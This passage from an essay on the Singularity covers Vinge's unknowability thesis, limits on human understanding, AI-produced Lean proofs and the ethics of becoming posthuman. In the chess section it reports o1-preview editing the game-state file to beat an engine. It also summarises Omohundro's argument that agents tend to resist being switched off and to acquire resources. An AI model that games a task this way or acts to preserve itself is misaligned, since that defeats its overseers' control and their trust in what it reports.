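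This is a good answer to the claim that we can know nothing, but it isn't very comforting. Insects acquired their models over many generations, as those with wrong models died. The dodo had never lived with people, so it did not run away from the sailors who killed it. A butterfly's instincts don't help it when a farmer ploughs up the meadow, either.

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he would defend a milder one, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He had also begun to take seriously the idea of a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it drew on a vast amount of unconscious work. Such a being might be able to tell us what it had decided but not how, much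 as people can't explain how they recognise a face.

Hanson accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", but by the end he complained that Vinge seemed to be saying only that big changes will come when there are superhumans. The complaint is fair, since "less understandable" doesn't specify how much less. In 2010, Vinge still thought nobody had learned anything more about life after the Singularity, but he had changed his analogy from the rise of humans to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared half a billion years ago. In this analogy, there would be a great variety of new minds, and what was true of one might not be true of another.

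### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the situation of someone who can't predict a smarter agent's actions but can predict something about the result. Suppose a novice watches Magnus Carlsen play a club player rated 1,500 and can, generously, guess each of Carlsen's moves one time in three. Her chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is (1/3)^40, or about one in twelve billion billion. But according to the rating formula, the club player would score only about one point in every 2,850 games. The formula is rough for such a large gap, but she can be almost certain that Carlsen will win.

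She can also be unsure of Carlsen's moves without thinking they are random. Suppose she gives odds for every possible move in each position, and her odds are accurate, so that moves she rates at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time. A program that picked its moves at random according to her odds would look just like Carlsen to her, one move at a time. But it would play far worse, because it would regularly choose moves that seem reasonable to a novice and lose a piece. She therefore knows something about Carlsen that isn't in her odds, which is that his moves, whatever they are, will tend to make him win.

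She can know this because she knows what Carlsen is trying to do and how good he is at it. If she is wrong about his goal, her prediction can be badly wrong. For example, if he is playing a child and wants to let the child win, his skill makes it nearly certain that he will lose.

A prediction can also fail because the agent has options that the observer hasn't considered. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Anyone who had correctly judged how well the models played would have expected the engine to win. But in some runs OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that recorded the position, giving itself a winning game, and the engine resigned.

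Skill is also hard to measure outside games. Chess ratings summarise thousands of results between players who all want to win, and there is no such rating for running an economy. People might not know a superhuman AI's goals, all its options or how good it was at most things, so they couldn't rely on Vingean uncertainty to predict much. Bostrom's suggestion helps only if the AI's makers manage to give it the values they intend, which is the problem of alignment.

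### What any agent has to deal with

Some predictions don't require knowing an agent's goals, and the most reliable of these come from physics. A signal between two data centres 10,000 kilometres apart takes at least 33 milliseconds, because nothing travels faster than light. To a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, that would feel like more than nine hours. Such a mind could hardly think a single thought across the planet. It would have to do most of its thinking in one place, or become more like a group of people who write to each other.

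Nielsen gave an example of how much we can still learn from known physics. In 1982 physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using only principles known since the 1920s. Limits like these are only as certain as the physics behind them. In his replies, Vinge suggested that some barriers we regard as permanent may be our own misconceptions.

Scarcity allows a weaker inference. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to paint both need electricity and hardware, and neither can achieve much if someone switches it off. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals would therefore tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The argument is much stronger for an agent whose goal is never finished than for one that wants to prove one theorem and then stop. We also can't infer from it whether the agent would buy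 its electricity or steal it from people nearby.

If AI systems compete, people can predict something about which kinds will become common, whatever the systems think about. Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems put more effort into copying themselves, so that their numbers grow 10 per cent a year relative to the others. They will be the majority after about 48 years. This assumes that the competition continues, whereas Bostrom suspected that there might be no competing agents at all. Even where selection operates, it supports only general predictions. A biologist who knew nothing about Earth could deduce that its most common animals would be good at leaving descendants, but not that giraffes would exist.

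### Undiscovered, unwieldy and closed

An idea can be beyond someone's reach in at least three ways, and arguments about posthumans often run them together:

- An undiscovered idea is one that nobody has had yet, but that people could understand once someone explained it. When the biologist T. H. Huxley read about natural selection, he thought how stupid he had been not to think of it himself.
- An unwieldy idea has parts that people can understand, but it is too long or complicated for anyone to follow as a whole.
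- A closed idea is one that no human could understand with any amount of explanation, time or paper, as a dog can't understand calculus.

One example of an unwieldy idea in mathematics is a proof published by three computer scientists in 2016. They showed that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red and blue, at least one equation of the form a² + b² = c² will have all three numbers in the same colour. Each step is simple logic, but the full proof took up 200 terabytes. Many machines are unwieldy too. In the 1998 discussion (Finney and colleagues), one contributor observed that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that companies already make things too complex for one mind to grasp.

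Undiscovered ideas are a familiar problem, and teams and computers can help a lot with unwieldy ones. Only closed ideas would be impossible for anyone to grasp, so it matters whether any exist.

### Bats and closed minds

The best-known argument that something is beyond human understanding is about experience. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by shrieking and listening to the echoes. We have only our own experience to draw on when we try to imagine this. If we picture having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and hanging upside down in an attic all day, we imagine only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does. Nagel concluded that there are probably facts about experience that humans will never be able to state or understand.

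If this is true of bats, it is probably true of many posthumans. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows. Nobody knows what it would be like to have a self that grew and shrank to suit the task.

Nagel's argument limits what we can know about such a being's experience, but it hardly limits how well we could predict its behaviour. Biologists know in detail how a bat closes in on a moth, without knowing how the moth seems to the bat. Nagel himself thought that a Martian without sight could understand lightning and rainbows as physical events, though not how they look to us.

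Colin McGinn, another philosopher, argued more broadly in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989) that a mind can be cognitively closed to a theory, meaning that its ways of forming concepts can't reach an understanding of that theory. A monkey may understand things that a rat can't, and he saw no reason why another kind of mind couldn't understand things that we can't. His example was how the brain produces consciousness. We can't observe neurons by looking inward or consciousness by examining a brain. He argued that any concept scientists invent to explain what they see in the brain will be another physical concept, so it will also leave out consciousness. McGinn believed that there is a natural explanation but that we will never grasp it.

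Daniel Dennett replied that the monkey is a poor comparison. Monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, since they can't even ask about them. Humans can ask how brains produce consciousness, and it would be strange if a creature could fully understand a question but be unable in principle to understand its answer. That is still possible, though, and there may be questions that we can't ask. McGinn's argument also depends on a prediction about future science, that new physical concepts will always leave consciousness out. Even if he is right about consciousness, it wouldn't follow that we couldn't understand a superhuman engineer's designs.

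### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch thinks that nothing is closed to humans. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) goes roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory, and a greater mind would be a physical process.
2. People can create explanations of any kind. They understand stars and atoms, although evolution never prepared them for either.
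3. So a greater mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory.
4. People can increase their own speed and memory with paper, computers and perhaps changes to their brains.
5. So people can understand anything that any mind can.

He thinks the alternative is close to believing in the supernatural, because it means we can't explain part of the world. This seems too strong, because some other mind could still fully explain an idea that is closed to us.

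The second step is the weakest. The universality of computers doesn't show that people can explain everything that can be explained, because running a program isn't the same as understanding it. The evidence that people can is science's success with so many subjects, but that record would look much the same if some explanations were beyond us, because we wouldn't have noticed them.

Memory is an obstacle too. Experiments suggest that people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, though they get round this by grouping things. A chess grandmaster sees a castled king and its pawns as one item, which leaves room for others. Some ideas may not divide into convenient groups, but nobody has a clear example.

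Lifespan sets a firmer limit. Someone who read a page every two minutes, eight hours a day, would read about five million pages in 60 years. She could not finish an explanation that was impossible to shorten to that length, even if every page was easy. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that some short statements have only enormously long proofs within a given system of rules.

Deutsch would answer that technology can fix this, and it might. But the person who understood the explanation would be amplified, with a longer life or a larger memory, so Deutsch's claim is about what humans could become through IA. People who make decisions about posthumans in the next twenty years will have to do so with roughly the minds they have now.

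### Posthumans without a guarantee

The philosopher David Roden, in *Posthuman Life* (2014), thinks that arguments like these can't settle the matter in advance. He defines posthumans by what he calls disconnection. Humans are part of a huge interdependent system that includes their tools, cities, farm animals and institutions. A posthuman would be a being that descended from this system through technical changes and became able to live outside it and pursue its own ends. It needn't be more intelligent than a human. A fairly simple robot that repaired itself and lived on sunlight in a desert might qualify.

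Roden argues that nothing about posthumans is guaranteed to make sense to us. Some philosophers disagree. Donald Davidson, for instance, held that we can only count something as having beliefs if we could interpret it, which would make an utterly alien mind a contradiction. Roden replies that claims about what every mind must be like come from reflecting on our own minds, which we don't know very well. For example, most people can see the difference between two very similar reds side by side but can't tell later which one they are looking at. If having an experience doesn't reveal everything about it, then studying our own experience can't tell us what all possible minds have in common. He thinks we could find out about posthumans only by meeting them or becoming them.

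This argument is persuasive against anyone who claims to know that posthumans will be intelligible. But the lack of a guarantee that we could understand them doesn't mean that we couldn't. Posthumans that people had built, or that had grown out of people, might well be easier for us to understand than bats are.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Researchers can test some of this in chess, where engines already play far better than people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that DeepMind's AlphaZero uses and people don't. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. The team compared its internal activity on good and worse lines of play, and extracted patterns that seemed to stand for strategic concepts. They discarded concepts that already explained human games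 well and those that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples.

They then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles built around the remaining concepts. The players tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, and AlphaZero couldn't have done so.

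People had not discovered these ideas, but could learn them from examples. Only four players took part, so some of their improvement could have come from practice or chance. The researchers also kept only concepts that a weaker player could learn, which removed those most likely to be closed or unwieldy. The experiment therefore can't show how much of AlphaZero's play people could learn. Most of an engine's advantage may come from examining far more positions than any human could, rather than from concepts.

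### Proofs that nobody has understood

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have fully solved 63 per cent of the problems, and that 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean. If the proofs are right, many settle questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of them had apparently been understood by any human yet.

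One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that no fast algorithm can find even a slightly better approximate answer to many practical problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. They were fairly sure that the result was correct because it had a Lean version. But her first impression was that the paper read like the work of someone on psychedelics, full of references to earlier research with no explanation of why they mattered.

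People can be confident in a proof they can't follow because Lean checks the steps. They need to check only that the statement being proved is the right one, which is much less work but isn't trivial. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code's definition of a prime accidentally included every odd number, a proof would be easy and Lean would accept it, but it wouldn't prove the conjecture. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

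OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had a more surprising mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. So a mathematician who studied the paper to find out why the result is true could have been studying an argument that no computer had checked.

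Computers can also check a proof much faster than people can understand it. On 16 October, OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain calculations must take. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), the company had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the next day, but human experts had not yet reviewed the result.

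The clearest case so far is an AI proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November, five physicists announced that they were satisfied with the proof after checking that its Lean code, about a million lines long, matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. OpenAI had not published that version, so outsiders couldn't try to understand it.

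If an argument has no Lean version, somebody has to understand it before anyone can trust it. OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign in one of them, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

None of this suggests that the proofs are beyond humans. Some are probably just badly written. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that as a journal editor he would have put one of them straight in the bin, but editors make the same complaint about papers by humans. Others are long. The Yang-Mills proof builds on methods that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would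 have finished the proof by the 1990s. People were evidently making progress on Unique Games too. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

People may also understand more of these proofs with time. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that the result had inspired further work by August. That is the company's own account, but mathematicians usually need to understand at least part of a proof to build on it.

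Evidence of this kind can never show that an idea is closed to human minds. If mathematicians understand a proof in ten years, it wasn't closed, but if they don't, it may only be unwieldy, or they may lack an undiscovered idea that would make it simple. Similarly, a chimpanzee that could consider the question couldn't tell from its own failure to learn calculus whether calculus was closed to chimpanzees.

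Lean also helps only with questions that people can state exactly. Mathematicians can define what would count as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, even though they haven't found one. Nobody can define a good constitution in a form that a computer could check, so if a superhuman mind recommended one, people would have to understand its reasons, trust it, or try the constitution and see what happened.

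## Judging a future one cannot picture

Someone offered the chance to become posthuman would face much the same difficulty as people considering that constitution. She couldn't picture the new life well enough to compare it with her own, and turning it down would also be a choice. Philosophers disagree about whether she could have a good reason either to accept or to refuse.

### Bostrom's larger space

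Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defends two claims: some posthuman lives would be very good, and for most people alive now it could be very good to become posthuman. He sets aside cost, feasibility and the effects on society, and asks only how well such a life would go for the person living it. His most general argument, which also appears in his earlier essay "Transhumanist Values", runs roughly as follows:

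1. People with human capacities can live in only so many ways. Beings with posthuman capacities could live in far more, because they would have more time and could think and feel things that humans can't.
2. Nothing but a lack of imagination suggests that the human part of this range contains all the best lives.
3. So the rest of the range probably contains some very good ones.

Bostrom compares humanity to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and tells the others that so much land is likely to hold great riches.

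The sage had seen the land, but nobody has seen a posthuman life. A larger range of possible lives probably also includes some worse than any human has had. Suppose that one posthuman life in a thousand would be better than the best human life, and the rest would be worse. Becoming posthuman would then be a good choice for people who could try many of these lives and keep the best, but not for people who had to keep the first one they tried. The argument therefore supports exploring posthuman lives much more strongly than it supports committing to one.

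Bostrom considers a theory on which something is valuable for a person if she would value it when perfectly rational, well informed and acquainted with it. He is therefore not asking anyone to adopt alien values. Romantic love, for example, may one day be good for a child who can't see why adults make such a fuss about it. But a human might have to become posthuman to get acquainted with a posthuman pleasure, and it is then unclear whether her approval comes from her old values or new ones.

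He also notes that people who already have a lot of some ability seem especially likely to want more of it, and they are the best judges available. But he admits that they may have developed the ability because they already wanted it unusually strongly.

### What Agar thinks people would lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against enhancement of this kind in *Humanity's End* (2010), though not against all enhancement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) notes that he had defended a liberal form of eugenics in an earlier book. He accepts improvements up to about the best that humans can now achieve, but objects to going far beyond, say, Einstein's intellect or Jeanne Calment's lifespan of 122 years.

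Agar's main idea is species relativism, the view that members of one species may be right to value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. A human could therefore be right to refuse a posthuman life even if a posthuman would be right to love it. Suppose a woman treasures Sunday lunch with her brother, and after enhancement she can predict everything he will say. She may have better conversations with her new friends, but by the standards she held before, she has lost one of the best things in her life.

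In response to a similar worry, Bostrom says that people who learn to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. This is believable for music but less convincing for lunch with another person, who can notice that their companion is bored.

In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) doubts that species has much to do with it. People disagree deeply about what matters, and even if they share some values, these may include a dislike of human limits rather than a wish to stay human. Agar defines a species as a group whose members can interbreed, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to interbreeding. But the woman's loss would be just as great if she could still have children with an ordinary man.

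Agar's remaining claim is about trade-offs. He accepts that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but fears they would give up other things they value in exchange. He predicts, for instance, that people who didn't age would become terrified of accidents. A trip with a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens life by an average of 21 minutes for someone with 40 years left, and by about 17 hours for someone with 2,000 years left. Some extra caution would make sense, but 20-year-olds already have far more years to lose than 80-year-olds, and they aren't generally thought to be more cautious.

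Agar and Bostrom both appeal to values people have now, so much of their disagreement is about what enhancement would do to a person, which neither can settle by argument alone.

### Paul's argument about transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people can't settle it by imagination either. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say that they love it, but that you have to become one to understand why. The argument can be set out in five steps:

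1. People usually make a big personal choice by imagining what each possible life would be like for them, then picking the one that seems better.
2. Nobody can know what a truly new kind of experience is like before having it. No description of light blue is enough for someone who has never seen colour.
3. So a person can't work out beforehand how much the new life would be worth to her.
4. The experience would also change what she cares about most, so her present and later selves might value the same life very differently.
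5. So if she chooses by imagining the new life, her choice isn't rational.

Decision theorists usually multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. An even chance of winning $105 or losing $100, for example, is worth $2.50 on average. On Paul's view, someone considering a posthuman life might know the probabilities and still have no values to multiply them by.

If people cannot picture a post-human future, imagining it gives them no better grounds for refusing it than for accepting it. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) argues that neither having a child nor remaining childless is a rational choice if people decide by imagining what having a child would be like for them. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine their 170th birthday, with "music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Readers who find this attractive are probably imagining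 very good Mozart, and those who refuse because they picture themselves cold and alone are imagining a lonely human life instead of a post-human one.

But Paul's conclusion covers only choices that depend on what the life would be like. A researcher might accept enhancement because she hopes to solve alignment, and a woman with early dementia might accept it because she knows what will happen otherwise. People can also have good reason to refuse a life they can't imagine. A mother who knew that a treatment would end her love for her daughter could refuse it without knowing what her life would be like afterward.

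### Asking others, trusting a later self, or simply finding out

The most natural reply to Paul is that people can ask someone who has had the experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* describes a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can say what looking is like. It seems rational to look. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) add that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough for a rough estimate of their value.

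Nobody has been radically enhanced yet, so there is nobody to ask what it is like. Blackford compares it to an open-ended adventure rather than to training as a doctor, since a medical student has met doctors. Reports from the first enhanced people could help, but they would have the same weakness as the vampires' reports. Suppose a woman thinks a treatment is as likely to be bad as good by the values people had before it. If it is good, 95 per cent of patients will praise it. If it is bad, 90 per cent will still praise it, because it changes what they like. One favourable report then raises her confidence that the treatment is good from 50 per cent to only 51. If only 30 per cent would praise a bad treatment, the same report would raise her confidence to 76 per cent. Patients' unenhanced husbands, wives and old friends might be better witnesses, at least about whether the patients were still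 kind.

Another reply appeals to the values people want to have in the future. Blackford points out that people already welcome some changes in their own values, as children do when they want to grow up. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew goes further and proposes that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves. Suppose that, compared with her present life, a woman rates a posthuman life at −10, and her later self would rate it at +50. If she gives the later self a tenth of the weight, the total is −4 and she should refuse, but if she gives it a fifth, the total is +2 and she should accept. Nobody knows the right weight, or how to put the ratings of two such different selves on one scale. A pill that made her ecstatic about sorting buttons might also score well, because her later self would rate that life highly.

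Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery. A person may want to find out what the new life is like and who she would become, and she can act on that wish without predicting the answer. This could be a good enough reason for a volunteer with no dependants. But it doesn't help her choose between two transformations, and it would be a poor reason for parents choosing a child's genes or for a government choosing for millions of people.

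### Fifty small steps

Another response is to imagine the change as a series of small steps instead of one leap. Ana, a healthy woman of 40, can have one treatment a year for fifty years. Each makes her slightly more able, and she can stop whenever she likes. Before each treatment she talks to someone who has just had it, and she understands nearly everything he tells her about his life. By the tenth treatment she is as able as anyone alive today, and by the fiftieth she spends her days on things that humans have no names for.

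Each stage is intelligible from the one before, but it doesn't follow that the last is intelligible from the first. In a row of fifty paint samples, any two neighbours may look the same although the row runs from red to yellow. Suppose that each stage can understand a fixed share of what matters in the next, and that the losses multiply:

| Share understood at each step | Across 10 steps | Across 25 steps | Across 50 steps |
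|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
| 90% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |

The table shows how people could understand their neighbours very well and the far end of the row hardly at all, though understanding isn't really a quantity, and a clever enough teacher might recover some of what is lost. If people at all fifty stages were alive at once, each could explain the next stage to the one before, like a chain of interpreters. Simple messages such as "I still love my daughter" or "don't do this" would probably survive best.

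Ana's consent has a similar gap, because she agrees to each of fifty steps but never to the whole change. This isn't always a problem. Someone who goes on fifty one-mile walks has agreed to every mile, even if she would have refused a fifty-mile walk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, which may begin with coffee and then dinner, and after decades has changed both people in ways they could not have imagined.

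Consenting to enhancement treatments one at a time becomes a problem if the treatments affect a person's willingness to continue, as each drink can affect a drinker's decision about the next. If the twelfth treatment makes Ana keener on enhancement, her consent to the thirteenth is partly an effect of the twelfth. At the start she could agree to a rule, such as continuing for as long as she wants to, but she would be consenting to a procedure whose result she can't foresee.

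Ana could add a safeguard like one described by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In his example, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit land and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her to regard him as dead if he loses his ideals. Ana could likewise list what she refuses to lose, and ask a friend who isn't having the treatments to compare her each year with the woman she was at 40. Comparing her only with the year before could miss a loss too gradual to notice from one year to the next. The drawback is that Ana might become wiser and still be bound by her earlier mistakes.

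### Looking back from the last step

Vinge thought that even the kindest possible Singularity would raise a problem about identity. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a tape loop. But if it grew large enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

The later Ana might remember everything about the woman she was at 40 and still not care much about her. Philosophers distinguish direct psychological links, such as shared memories and aims, from a chain of overlapping links. Ana's chain is unbroken, but the last Ana may share few of her original aims. If the chain matters, Ana has a selfish reason to care about all her later selves. If the direct links matter, that reason weakens with each step, until her concern for the last Ana is more like concern for a great-granddaughter. Such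 concern can still be a good reason to act, since people save for their descendants.

Bostrom would say that becoming posthuman is no worse than growing up. Adults have few of a toddler's aims and hardly any of her memories, yet we don't think growing up is bad for her. He thinks identity is most likely to survive if the person keeps her old abilities, memories and relationships, and chooses each gradual step freely. The comparison is a strong answer to the view that every deep change is a kind of death. But a toddler has no marriage or life's work to abandon, and she grows into a kind of person she already sees around her. Bostrom accepts that commitments can matter. If a man has promised himself to a wife who strongly wants him to stay human, becoming posthuman might be bad for him overall.

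### How the routes compare

Ana's story fits some forms of amplification much better than others.

| Route | Who consents | Small steps | Going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and implants | The user | Yes | Usually possible |
| Genetic selection | The parents, but not the child | Only over generations | Impossible |
| Edited emulation | The volunteer, then the emulation | Yes, after one huge step | Possible, but restoring an old copy may end the edited mind |
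| AI | Developers, and perhaps governments | Yes, if developers wait | Possible only while people can manage without it |

If adults are amplified gradually, somebody could understand and accept each change. Genetic selection doesn't allow this, because the child begins at the new level and never chooses it over the old one. AI doesn't require it, because a company can build a much more capable machine without anyone having understood the stages in between.

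But developers could also introduce AI in small steps. They already release models that are each a little better than the last, and they could wait until people understood one before releasing the next. This would slow them down, and competitors might not wait. An AI system could also explain itself, perhaps more patiently than an enhanced person would. But a system good enough at explaining would probably be good at persuading too, so people would need a way to check its explanations.

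AI has one advantage over amplification in that the person judging it keeps her own mind. She can compare an AI system's tenth version with its first by the same standards, unless it has persuaded her to change them. If Ana amplifies her own mind, her standards may change along with the abilities she is judging. People may therefore understand the changes better with amplification, though their values may drift, while with AI they can keep their values but fall behind in understanding.

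Slow change doesn't guarantee that values survive. If Ana's colleagues all had the twelfth treatment, she might need it too to keep her job, so her consent would mean less. Some drift in values may be welcome, though. Blackford suggests that our ancestors might have prevented the decline of many sexual taboos, and of some old reasons for going to war, if they had foreseen it.

### What caution costs

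If people can't judge the destination, it seems sensible to keep their options open, prefer reversible steps, and delay the rest. The value of delay depends on how much they can learn by waiting. Suppose a permanent change is equally likely to be worth +100 or −80 to someone. Accepting it now is worth 10 on average. If she could wait and find out for certain which it was, she would accept only the good version, and the offer would be worth 50 on average, so waiting would be worth up to 40. Waiting would be worth up to 17.5 if the evidence pointed the right way only three times in four, and nothing if she learned nothing from it.

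Delay is therefore useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. Careful study of animals and computer models could reveal many physical dangers, but if Paul is right, nobody can learn what the new life is like until someone lives it. Blackford recommends trying moderate enhancement before radical enhancement, with pauses to assess the results, so that at least some people could describe moderate enhancement from experience.

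People also die during a delay, about 60 million each year, and some of them might have wanted a longer or greater life. A woman of 80 would almost certainly die before a thirty-year delay ended, so she would never have the choice. But extinction would take away every option for everyone, so a long delay could still be worthwhile if it made extinction much less likely.

Taking only reversible steps has a different drawback, because it rules out methods that might work better, such as genetic ones. Some steps that seem reversible also aren't fully so. Paul notes that an experience can have permanent effects even if the action that led to it can be undone. If Ana reversed her thirtieth treatment, she might remember having understood things that she no longer could. That could hurt her more than never having started, and she may have started because she knew she could go back.

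Keeping options open has limits too. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised people facing a life-changing decision to soften the break with their old life and put off the point of no return, as couples do when they live together before marrying. But many good things, including marriage and children, depend on giving up alternatives. A society that kept every option open would also have to allow the building of a superhuman AI, and a single impatient group could then build one.
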